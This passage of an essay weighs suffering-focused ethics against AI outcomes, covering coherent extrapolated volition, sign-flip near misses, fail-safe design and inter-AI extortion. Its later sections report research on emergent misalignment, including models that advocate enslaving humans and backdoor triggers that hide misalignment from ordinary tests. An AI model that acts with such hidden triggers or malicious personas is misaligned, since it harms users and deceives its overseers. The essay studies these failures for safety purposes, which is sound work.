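- She has "grown up farther together" with other people, instead of reflecting alone in a padded cell.

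The AI would act only where the resulting wishes agree well enough. A strong and clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60%, so this isn't a majority vote. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account that Yudkowsky helped to write, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and leave the toppings alone. If people seemed to agree on nothing, the designers should suspect a flaw in their method.

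Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to rule out a narrow range of futures than to steer humanity into a narrow range. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. The AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop us from destroying the cheesecakes we have. This rule suits suffering reducers, who mostly want to rule things out. It would help them less with preventing space settlement altogether, which would rule out a very wide range of futures.

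CEV also rests on a metaethical theory, a form of subjectivism on which a person who asks what is right is asking what an idealised version of themselves would want. Tomasik says he would favour a reasonable extrapolation of his own values, but the theory doesn't tell him to favour an extrapolation of everybody's. Yudkowsky would include everybody because doing anything else would make him "a jerk", and because people can agree on a procedure when they can't agree on an outcome. Arbital compares people like this to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but would both let an AI settle it by the same rules of evidence. The comparison suits realists better than subjectivists, because there is only one correct answer about the electron's mass.

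### Tomasik's objections

In his 2013 LessWrong critique, Tomasik predicted that nobody would ever build CEV. He couldn't imagine the US military choosing it over something that kept America dominant, and he expected a company's AI to reflect the values of whoever ran the project. He preferred to make concern for wild animals so mainstream that even generals and executives would share some of it by the time advanced AI arrived. A moral realist can accept this argument, since it rests on predictions about politics.

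Tomasik also objected that the choice of whose minds to extrapolate already imposes somebody's values. Why include living humans but not animals, the dead or people who might have been born? A realist can agree that the designers can't avoid this moral choice but may think that one answer is correct, whereas Tomasik calls the choice "totally arbitrary".

Arbital argues that living humans are an obvious place to stop when choosing whose values to extrapolate, because they are the ones who could fight over the AI or withdraw their support. If they would want to include animals after reflection, the AI will do so anyway. A commenter on that page doubted that this is so obvious, because a rich person might want to weight people by their present influence, and a mother of many children might want to count future generations.

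Small differences in method could change the result too. Tomasik thinks human values consist of "a thousand random shards of intuition", and that the outcome may depend on which shards the procedure emphasises. The order of the steps can also matter. A forum post, *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, recommends making humanity's values coherent before extrapolating them, because agreement becomes harder the further you extrapolate. Suppose three people must decide whether to spread wildlife to other planets, and each will oppose it only if she accepts both claims in the table.

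| | Animal suffering matters as much as human suffering | Preventing suffering matters more than spreading life | Spread wildlife? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | Yes | Yes | No |
| Olga | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pia | No | Yes | Yes |

If the AI works out each person's verdict and then combines the verdicts, the result is two to one in favour of spreading wildlife. If it combines their values first, the group accepts both claims by two to one and wildlife stays on Earth. Under CEV, how strongly people want something would count as well as how many want it, but somebody would still have to choose whether to combine values or verdicts.

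This objection is strongest for subjectivists, because if there is no moral truth for reflection to find, the method of reflection partly creates the answer. If reflection does lead people to the moral truth, all good methods should eventually give the same answer. But a realist who doubts that reflection reliably finds the truth should worry too.

Tomasik's most personal objection is that "humanity's values are not my values". Some people want to spread life through the universe regardless of suffering, or to create new universes in laboratories because it would be cool. Others want unbelievers to suffer eternal torture. He hopes some of these wishes would disappear if people understood what they involved. But people who have thought long and hard about abortion still disagree about it, and he expects some other conflicts to persist in the same way.

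He doesn't need to claim that these people are mistaken, so this is a subjectivist's objection. A realist like Vinding could say instead that humanity might reflect carefully and still get the answer wrong, and that the AI should do what is right. Arbital replies that designers can't just program in the word "right", because they have to give the AI a question whose answer it can compute. Hewitt could suggest the felt badness of experiences, but nobody knows how to measure that either.

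### Would reflection remove the cruel values?

Several LessWrong users defended CEV in the comments on Tomasik's critique. One granted that the proposal leaves a lot open but said the values it could produce are still systematically better than those of any other class of value systems they knew. Another replied that CEV can produce any values that anyone holds, if you extrapolate only the people who hold them. That is true of extrapolation in general, but Yudkowsky's proposal includes everybody alive, which constrains the outcome. The wildlife example shows that it may still leave important questions open.

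The same defender warned that excluding some people's values would start a race, because anyone who expected to be excluded would have a reason to build a superintelligence first. The mistakes people make in a hurry could do far more harm than slightly worse values. The argument is strong if the differences in values are slight, but Tomasik thinks some of them could determine whether there is astronomical suffering. He was also almost certain that if he started working towards CEV, other people trying to shape the future's values wouldn't follow his example.

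The defenders' most hopeful reply was that cruel values would not survive extrapolation. They argued that children's wish not to be tortured would outweigh a wish to torture sinful children, and that a little more wisdom would probably remove the cruel wish anyway. Other commenters asked how anyone could guarantee this. One complained that CEV's supporters can dismiss any ugly value by saying that we wouldn't hold it if we knew more.

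The reply is convincing for harm that people cause only as a side effect, as in factory farming, because a superintelligence could make hamburgers without cows. But Tomasik quotes Ned Hettinger, who holds that respecting nature "includes painful killings for the purpose of life support". The user JGWeissman suspected that many people defend predators only because ecosystems would collapse without them, a problem that future technology might solve. Tomasik expected some environmentalists to keep their view even if it did.

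The case of the children is also easier because they are human, so CEV counts their wish not to be tortured, whereas it doesn't count a gazelle's wish not to be eaten. Arbital says that animals don't need votes because a small minority that strongly opposes hurting them should prevail if nobody else gains much from hurting them. That might end factory farming, but it is less likely to protect gazelles from predators, because other people love wild nature as it is.

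Arbital does consider a case in which the minority loses because 90% of people, even after ideal reflection, would want to own artificial people and be free to hurt them. The proposed safeguard is to extrapolate the volition of the project's contributors and use it as a check on humanity's verdict. If the check rejects the verdict, the AI tries again without the parts of people's volitions that would ignore everyone else if they had unchecked power. If the check rejects that result too, the AI shuts down. This gives artificial people some protection, but only if the contributors care about them, and it gives the contributors' values the special status that CEV was meant to avoid.

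### Tomasik's update and the price of a threat

Tomasik later added a note saying that, as of 2013–2014, he had become more sympathetic to "at least the spirit of CEV". He still thought nobody was likely to implement it in pure form and worried about the conclusions it might produce. But compromise now appealed to him more, as it did when he reconsidered values spreading, because it means giving up some of what you want to avoid ending up with nothing. He thought democracy and intellectual discussion could help approximate CEV.

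The terms of a compromise depend on what happens if the parties don't agree. In a 2023 addition to the Arbital page, Yudkowsky accepted a criticism by Thomas Cederborg of one way of setting those terms, in which a random person becomes dictator if negotiations fail. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everybody else. If hell is worth −100 to the others and a future under any other dictator is worth 1, the lottery is worth

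$$0.99\times 1-0.01\times 100=-0.01.$$

The other 99% would rather give the 1% all the resources in the universe, in return for not creating hell, than risk the lottery. If hell is $h$ times as bad as the good future is good, the lottery has a negative value once the share of people who would create hell exceeds $1/(1+h)$. When $h$ is 10,000, about one person in 10,000 is enough. People who give more weight to suffering have a higher $h$, so they are easier to extort.

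Yudkowsky concluded that negotiations shouldn't start from such a lottery, and that anyone who might miss this problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. He added that humans of ordinary intelligence probably shouldn't try.

### Extrapolating the wishes of every sentient being

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret proposes *Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which extrapolates the wishes of all sentient beings, including animals and any digital minds that can feel. He points out that we would reject a version of CEV that extrapolated only the wishes of men, or only those of the chief executive of the company that built the AI. After reflection, men might care about women as much as they care about men, but women shouldn't have to rely on that.

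Moret thinks CEV is even riskier for animals and digital minds, because people care less about them than about other humans, as factory farming shows. A civilisation guided by CEV might spread wildlife to other planets or run huge numbers of simulations containing minds that suffer. These victims are also easier to create and neglect than human ones, since digital minds may be easy to copy, wild animals reproduce without anyone's help, and it may be hard to tell whether either is suffering. There is therefore at least a small chance that CEV would lead to astronomical suffering, which matters given the stakes.

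Under the sentientist version, new beings would count as soon as they existed. Moret thinks the AI would almost certainly stop their suffering, since they would be extremely opposed to it. He doesn't let the AI count beings who will exist after it acts, because it could then create vast numbers of minds with easily satisfied wishes, like the developer who creates 1,000 minds that want his car park. Moret replies that existing beings would foresee this trick and not want it. But some of them might want it very much if the new minds shared their goals. A LessWrong commenter had raised the same problem about CEV, imagining people who clone themselves to gain influence.

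One of the three objections Moret answers is that predators might still want violent things after extrapolation. He replies that their victims would count too, and that the desire to escape unbearable suffering is probably the strongest that any being can have. The number of insects is a bigger problem. Moret would include every being that has a non-negligible chance of being sentient, and Tomasik's rough figures in the LessWrong thread were $10^{10}$ humans and $10^{18}$ insects, or 100 million insects for each human. If insects qualify and every being has equal weight, the future would depend almost entirely on what an insect would want if it knew more and thought faster, and it is unclear what that means.

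Another objection is that it would be undemocratic, or jerkish, to include animals when most people don't want to. Moret replies that Yudkowsky includes young children and tribes who have never heard of AI, though they also have no power over the project. If leaving them out is unfair, so is leaving out other sentient beings who have no power. This is a good reply to the argument from fairness. But another argument for including people is that leaving them out starts a race to build AI, and that argument doesn't extend to animals, since they can't build one.

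The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy objects that replacing our values with those of vastly enhanced versions of ourselves would amount to replacing us. Moret answers that the AI would enhance only its models of our minds, not our minds. But a sufficiently detailed model might be conscious. One of the LessWrong commenters worried that CEV would create such models and then delete them. Suffering reducers would find it even worse if models of miserable beings were miserable too, and the sentientist version of CEV requires far more models.

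Moret doesn't claim that anyone should try to build his version of CEV. If the attempt narrowly failed, the AI might create many digital minds and misjudge their suffering, or a reversed sign might make it maximise the opposite of what everyone wants. People who prefer ordinary CEV might also react so strongly against his version that animals ended up worse off. He offers it as a policy that realists and anti-realists can both accept, and says it wouldn't necessarily find the moral truth if there is one.

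### Preferences that evolution may have distorted

Including more beings' preferences doesn't help if they all have the same fault. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, consider what follows for AI if natural selection shaped our values without regard to the moral truth. If evolution made us care too little about strangers and other species, an AI that faithfully follows our preferences will also care too little about them.

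CEV might correct some of this, because people who knew more would know where their preferences came from and might want the AI to discount the distorted ones. Dale and Saad mention a debunking argument that contempt for other species comes from our tribal tendencies. If this argument is sound, it may support protecting animals and AIs regardless of what people prefer. But an AI that applied the same reasoning too widely might also give up a justified concern for friends and family. Similar arguments also threaten the priority of suffering over happiness. Dale and Saad stress that debunking arguments are extremely controversial.

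Subjectivists still face part of the issue. Suppose a man believes that moral truth is whatever people would accept after full reflection, and also that wasting food is always wrong. If people would drop the belief about food on learning how it evolved, then it is false by his own theory.

Dale and Saad also worry that an AI successfully aligned in training might later come across a debunking argument by itself and change its values. They think it is safer for an AI to change its values too little than too much, because a mistaken change could make almost any powerful AI dangerous, while a correct one wouldn't by itself make a dangerous AI safe. They therefore suggest a parliament of AIs with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agree. This would probably stop a single bad argument from causing a disaster, but it could also leave existing suffering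 in place if too few members agree to stop it.

### Whose values do current systems learn?

Most recent work on language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, doesn't involve extrapolating anyone's wishes. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that these models absorb human values along with human knowledge, and that the real challenge is to make them apply those values intelligently. He also argues that they can't suffer, because feeling requires a vulnerable body that has to keep itself alive. If he is right, this removes one of Moret's worries, that language models could themselves be victims. Tomasik's objection about whose minds count still applies in full, because humans wrote the text and animals appear in it only as humans see them.

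The methods developers use to shape a model after this stage may not help animals either. According to *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026), Tse and colleagues (2025) argue that current alignment methods do not account for animals at all. These methods include training a model on people's ratings of its answers and training it to follow a written set of principles. Tse and colleagues expect models to spread harmful attitudes to animals as a result, though this is a hypothesis.

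*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an attempt to change this directly by training models on 2,700 artificial documents that associate a helpful AI assistant with compassion for animals. The models then scored higher on tests of compassionate behaviour, and the effect persisted after further ordinary training. One of the researchers' motives is that animal suffering may be the main moral concern of the far future if animal life spreads to other worlds and digital minds can't suffer.

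This is close to what Tomasik recommended in 2013, except that the researchers are influencing the AI itself and not the people who build it. We can't tell from scores on such tests what a superintelligence would do. If only 2,700 documents can make a model kinder to animals, someone who shares Hettinger's values could presumably write as many to move a model toward those values.

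## Which AI outcomes suffering-focused views fear and favour

A powerful AI might serve human values, pursue unrelated goals, or almost serve human values but get something important wrong. Several powerful AIs might also fight each other. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) argues that s-risks are about as severe and as probable as risks of extinction, and that superintelligent AI could either cause them or help prevent them. The claim about probability is hard to test. Gloor has also said that very good futures seem much more likely than very bad ones, because future people would bring about the good ones on purpose, while a very bad one requires things to go wrong in very specific ways.

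### An AI that serves human values

If an AI gives people what they want, the future will contain whatever suffering people want, tolerate or fail to notice. Gloor mentions simulations of nature run for their beauty, characters in elaborate virtual reality games, and insect-like digital minds that nobody thought to protect. A few sadists might also receive huge shares of the universe to use as they please. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* treats uncontrolled AI "aligned with flawed values" as a risk separate from misuse and misalignment, and warns that such an AI could make our present moral failings permanent.

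Tomasik also worries about cruelty, and not only from people who want unbelievers to suffer eternal torture. On his website, Reducing Suffering, he points out that in 2017 and 2018 many progressives enjoyed the personal misfortunes of people in the Trump administration. But he thinks basic human instincts would probably prevent the worst outcomes, since he can't imagine most people wanting as much suffering as is physically possible.

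An AI that cared about suffering even a little could run fewer or less detailed simulations and build slightly less efficient robots. Gloor thinks these changes would prevent most of the suffering an indifferent AI would cause. They wouldn't help where people want things that inherently involve suffering, such as real predators on other planets. We can only guess how much suffering people would insist on keeping.

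### An AI that is indifferent to human values

Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so a paperclip maximiser would probably spread through space and build computers there. Gloor fears that it might create minds as tools, such as robot overseers, robot scientists or smaller programs that learn through something like pain. It might also simulate the history of evolution for research. It would have no reason to accept a tiny loss of efficiency to reduce these minds' suffering.

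Nobody knows whether such programs could suffer, or whether a superintelligence would have any use for programs that do. Gloor argues that even a 5% chance that they can suffer would matter a great deal, because there might be so many of them.

Tomasik doubts that a future directed by humans would contain less suffering. An indifferent AI would have no inhibition against simulating creatures in unbearable pain, but people might deliberately fill space with minds, whereas an AI that misunderstood or ignored sentience might create far fewer. Suppose a human-directed future contains 1,000 times as many minds as an indifferent AI's future, and 1% of them suffer severely, compared with 50% in the AI's future. The human-directed future would then contain 20 times as many victims. If it contained only ten times as many minds, it would contain a fifth as many victims. Tomasik says he doesn't know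 enough to have firm opinions, which seems right, because no one can estimate how many minds each future would contain or what share of them would suffer.

### An AI that almost serves human values

Tomasik calls it a *near miss* when an AI gets human values slightly wrong. In his toy example, SignFlip, an AI contains a perfect description of what humans value, but an error reverses the sign, so it minimises everything its makers wanted it to maximise. It would fill every galaxy it could reach with torment, which an AI with no idea of human values could not aim to do.

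People make errors like this. In 2016, an aide to John Podesta, the chair of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff whether a warning sent to Podesta's email account was genuine. Charles Delavan, one of the IT staff, meant to reply that it was illegitimate but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into the account. A reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

In MisconfiguredMinds, a milder and perhaps more realistic case, people tell an AI to fill space with happy creatures, but it gets happiness slightly wrong and creates minds with severe depression or schizophrenia. Persuading people to care about animals could make this outcome worse. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so a computer might be able to simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed for one human. If the AI's makers have learned to care about cows, it may fill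 space with miserable cows instead of miserable people. Anyone who thinks a cow counts for more than a twenty-eighth of a human should consider the cow outcome worse.

SignFlip is especially awkward for suffering reducers. Suppose that by default the future will contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI that minimises suffering can at best prevent that millionth, but with its sign reversed it would create the maximum. If the probability of a reversal is $p$, giving the AI this goal changes expected suffering, as a share of the maximum, from

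$$10^{-6}\quad\text{to}\quad p.$$

Any $p$ above one in a million makes the goal harmful. Someone who wants to maximise happiness and gives no weight to suffering has little to fear from a reversal, because the default future contains little of the possible happiness. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic, and it ignores everything a concern for suffering might achieve before anyone builds such an AI.

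### Should suffering reducers support alignment research?

Near misses complicate the case for *alignment research*, which tries to make AI systems do what people want. An AI built with no such research would miss human values by a wide margin, and a perfectly aligned one wouldn't miss at all, so the risk of a near miss peaks somewhere in between. Nobody knows which side of that peak we are on.

Let $a$ be the suffering in a future with an aligned AI, $u$ the suffering with an indifferent AI, and $n$ the average suffering after a near miss. Suppose alignment research shifts probability away from the indifferent AI, moving an amount $x$ to success and $y$ to near misses. Expected suffering falls if

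$$x\,(u-a) > y\,(n-u).$$

If $a$ is 2, $u$ is 10 and $n$ is 1,000, the research has to produce about 124 successes for every near miss. If $n$ is 50, five successes are enough.

Gloor expects $a$ to be well below $u$, because an AI that cares about suffering would avoid creating it as a side effect. He also thinks the great majority of near misses would contain no more suffering than a typical future with an indifferent AI, though the worst could contain far more. He concludes that alignment research is roughly neutral or slightly positive for downside-focused views if researchers pay little attention to the worst failures, and strongly positive if they try hard to avoid them. If Tomasik's doubt is justified and $a$ is larger than $u$, even successful alignment would add suffering.

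I find Gloor's case much stronger for research aimed at particular failures than for alignment research in general. Making a sign error less likely lowers $y$ or $n$, which helps whatever the values of $a$ and $u$. Tomasik likewise thinks people who worry about near misses can probably do more by studying how to avoid them than by changing the total amount of alignment research.

### Fail-safe priorities

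Fail-safe work aims to make failure less terrible when nobody can guarantee success. Gloor favours AI systems that people can still correct after switching them on, which gives people more time to notice flaws. To prevent a race between developers, he suggests building an AI with limited effects on the world before anyone tries to build one that acts on human values as a whole. He and Yudkowsky advise against putting a complete description of human values into an early AI, because SignFlip can happen only if the AI has such a description.

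The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* applies the same idea to an AI's character. If an AI turns out to be misaligned, the center would prefer it to be indifferent rather than malicious, to cooperate, and to stay on Earth rather than spread through space.

Some precautions cost almost nothing, and people with any values can support them. Others reduce the chance of success. Suppose a safer design lowers the chance of a wonderful future from 60% to 55%, but also lowers the chance of a SignFlip disaster from 0.1% to 0.01%. If the wonderful future is worth 1 and the disaster is worth $-k$, the safer design is better when

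$$0.0009\,k > 0.05,\quad\text{that is, when } k \text{ exceeds about } 56.$$

A classical utilitarian who thinks the disaster is exactly as bad as the wonderful future is good would reject the safer design, but someone whose $k$ is about 100, Gloor's rough dividing line for downside-focused views, would choose it.

### Malicious characters in language models

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)'s *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes CLR's empirical research as the study of undesirable *personas* in language models. A persona is roughly a bundle of traits that tend to go together, such as dishonesty and contempt. CLR studies malicious personas because an AI that wanted to cause harm could produce outcomes much worse than the loss of everything valuable.

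The best-known contribution of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is to *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, including Niels Warncke, who now leads CLR's empirical research. They further trained language models on a narrow task, writing code with security flaws without telling the user. When asked questions unrelated to code, the models then said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. According to CLR's *Research* page, a later paper in *Nature* reports misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases.

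In one variation of the training, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the wider misbehaviour didn't appear. In another, the models learned to write insecure code only after a particular trigger. They were then misaligned only when the trigger was present, so an ordinary test could miss the problem. The first result suggests that the model learns from what the code implies about its author as well as from the code itself.

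Later studies found similar effects with more innocent training data. Mia Taylor and colleagues trained models on over a thousand examples of cheating on harmless tasks such as writing poetry. One model, GPT-4.1, then fantasised about dictatorship and encouraged users to poison their husbands. In another study, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time after training on expressions of unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture.

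These answers show that developers can bring out a nasty character in a model without intending to, which is what CLR fears in more powerful systems. They don't show that a model wants anyone to suffer, and the models trained to write insecure code were inconsistent, sometimes behaving normally.

CLR also helped develop a countermeasure called *inoculation prompting*. During training, researchers add an instruction to show the unwanted trait, and they remove it afterwards. For example, if all the training answers are in Spanish and in capitals, adding "You always speak in Spanish" teaches the model to use capitals but still answer in English. The instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. The method can leave a back door, because prompts similar to the instruction may still bring out the trait. CLR's 2026 publications include several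 attempts to fix this.

The work closest to s-risks is on spitefulness, the willingness to harm others for its own sake. In a constant-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so training that rewards winning also rewards making the opponent lose. CLR has investigated whether models trained on such games become spiteful in other settings, but its December 2025 review described this work as unpublished and gave no results. In its summer 2026 update, CLR said it had decided to focus its persona research on malevolent characters.

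### Threats and conflict between AI systems

Powerful AIs might also cause suffering on purpose to extort one another. If one AI cares about people, a rival can threaten to torture people unless the first AI hands over resources. The rival would have no reason to threaten an indifferent AI this way, so even perfect alignment creates a risk. Whoever cares most about suffering is the easiest to extort, as in the case of the 1% of people who sincerely want to create a hell.

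Conflict can also result from bad timing. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AIs each program a successor to demand 60% of some resource before either can verify what the other has done. The successors can't both get 60%, and neither can back down.

CLR's preferred remedy is a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. Suppose A and B are negotiating over the values of a future AI. A demands 50% influence, and B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. They agree beforehand to keep these demands, but if the negotiation fails, each will try to take over without using doomsday devices. In the table, A's payoff comes first, and the payoffs for failure are illustrative.

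| Result of the bargaining | Without the agreement | With the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts 20% | 20, 80 | 20, 80 |
| B accepts 50% | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Neither gives in | −100, −100 | 10, 10 |

The agreement changes only the last row, where it makes both sides better off. Neither side has to lower its demand or accept the other's idea of a fair share. In another version, the two sides simulate a war and honour its result instead of fighting a real one. Suffering reducers would have to ensure that nobody in the simulation could suffer.

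However, holding firm becomes more attractive when failure is less bad. Let $q$ be the probability that B gives in if A holds firm. Without the agreement, A should hold firm only if $50q-100(1-q)>20$, so $q$ must exceed 80%. With the agreement, the condition is $50q+10(1-q)>20$, so $q$ only has to exceed 25%. If A therefore holds firm more often, B may be worse off with the agreement than without it and refuse to sign.

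So each side needs assurance that the agreement hasn't raised the other's demands. One possible test is whether A would demand the same if B declined to take part. A stricter test is whether A would demand the same if it had known all along that B would decline. An AI might pass the first test by demanding 60% whether or not B takes part, but fail the second because it would have demanded only 50% if it had never expected an agreement. CLR doesn't yet know whether the stricter test is necessary.

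By CLR's account, *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives conditions under which each side would choose such an agreement and end up no worse off than if it had accepted the other's demand in full. In the example, this would guarantee A 20 and B 50. But the proof assumes that the parties commit themselves independently, can verify what the other would have done in different circumstances, and have certain beliefs about rivals who refuse to take part.

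A *surrogate goal* does something similar for threats. A gives its successor a strong aversion to something harmless, such as glass marbles of a certain size. B can then threaten to make marbles instead of threatening to torture people. If the successor gives in to both threats equally often, and making marbles takes B slightly fewer resources, B should prefer the marble threat. If B carries it out, nobody is tortured. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* page, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post, and Yudkowsky thought of something similar independently. A surrogate goal might also make SignFlip less harmful, since an AI that hated marbles most would mainly make marbles if its sign were reversed.

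One reader of *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* asked why powerful AIs wouldn't work this out themselves. DiGiovanni, who leads this work, agrees they probably would, but thinks early AIs or their developers might rule it out by mistake. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its goals without human approval. If a war then killed all the humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. Another reader thought smart agents could adopt a policy that makes threats unprofitable. DiGiovanni answered that the other side may have committed to a threat before learning about the policy.

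CLR published the agenda in April 2026, after a February workshop on what AI companies could do. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. CLR has published a short report on its first tests, but says very limited staff time is holding the work back. It's also unclear how much tests on current models reveal about the way far more powerful models would bargain.

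### Who shares these priorities

Almost everyone has reason to prevent malicious AI and wars between AIs. *A Case for Model Persona Research*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), says that preventing malicious personas probably reduces both s-risks and *existential risks*, which include human extinction. OpenAI and Anthropic have done follow-up work on emergent misalignment, and Anthropic also describes language models as actors who can play many characters, including the assistant. Safe Pareto improvements have had less attention outside CLR. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026) included a March seminar on them, but the speaker was a former CLR fellow.

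The Center for Reducing Suffering works on s-risks that AI might cause and on those from other sources, and Baumann's advice to address dysfunctional politics applies to AI too. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* also recommends political measures, asking governments and developers to keep AI under responsible human control and cooperate internationally. People with many different values could support these measures. The paper also asks governments and developers to give priority to preventing suffering, which is harder to accept for someone who cares as much about creating happiness.

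Suffering-focused values matter most when a precaution means giving up a lot of other value. Only someone who gives suffering a lot of extra weight would accept a five-percentage-point lower chance of a wonderful future to make a very unlikely disaster even less likely. Only someone with that weighting would prefer an indifferent AI to a human-directed one because it might create fewer minds. A classical utilitarian would also consider how many of those minds would have been happy.

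Vinding and Tomasik could disagree about metaethics and still use the same figures for $a$, $u$ and $n$. A realist might lower $u$ if she expected a superintelligence to discover that suffering is bad and act on the discovery. But realism alone doesn't imply that it would. Even on Gularte's view, the AI would have to represent suffering through experiences of its own, and it might not have any. If the realist gave the discovery a 20% chance and thought it would prevent all the suffering, $u$ would fall from 10 to 8. Alignment research would then look slightly less valuable, but an indifferent AI still wouldn't be safe.

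Metaethics could matter more in a negotiation. Someone who believes her demand is objectively right may refuse to lower it, and so may a subjectivist who cares about nothing else. Either of them could still accept a safe Pareto improvement, which leaves the demand unchanged and only makes failure less destructive if the other side refuses it.
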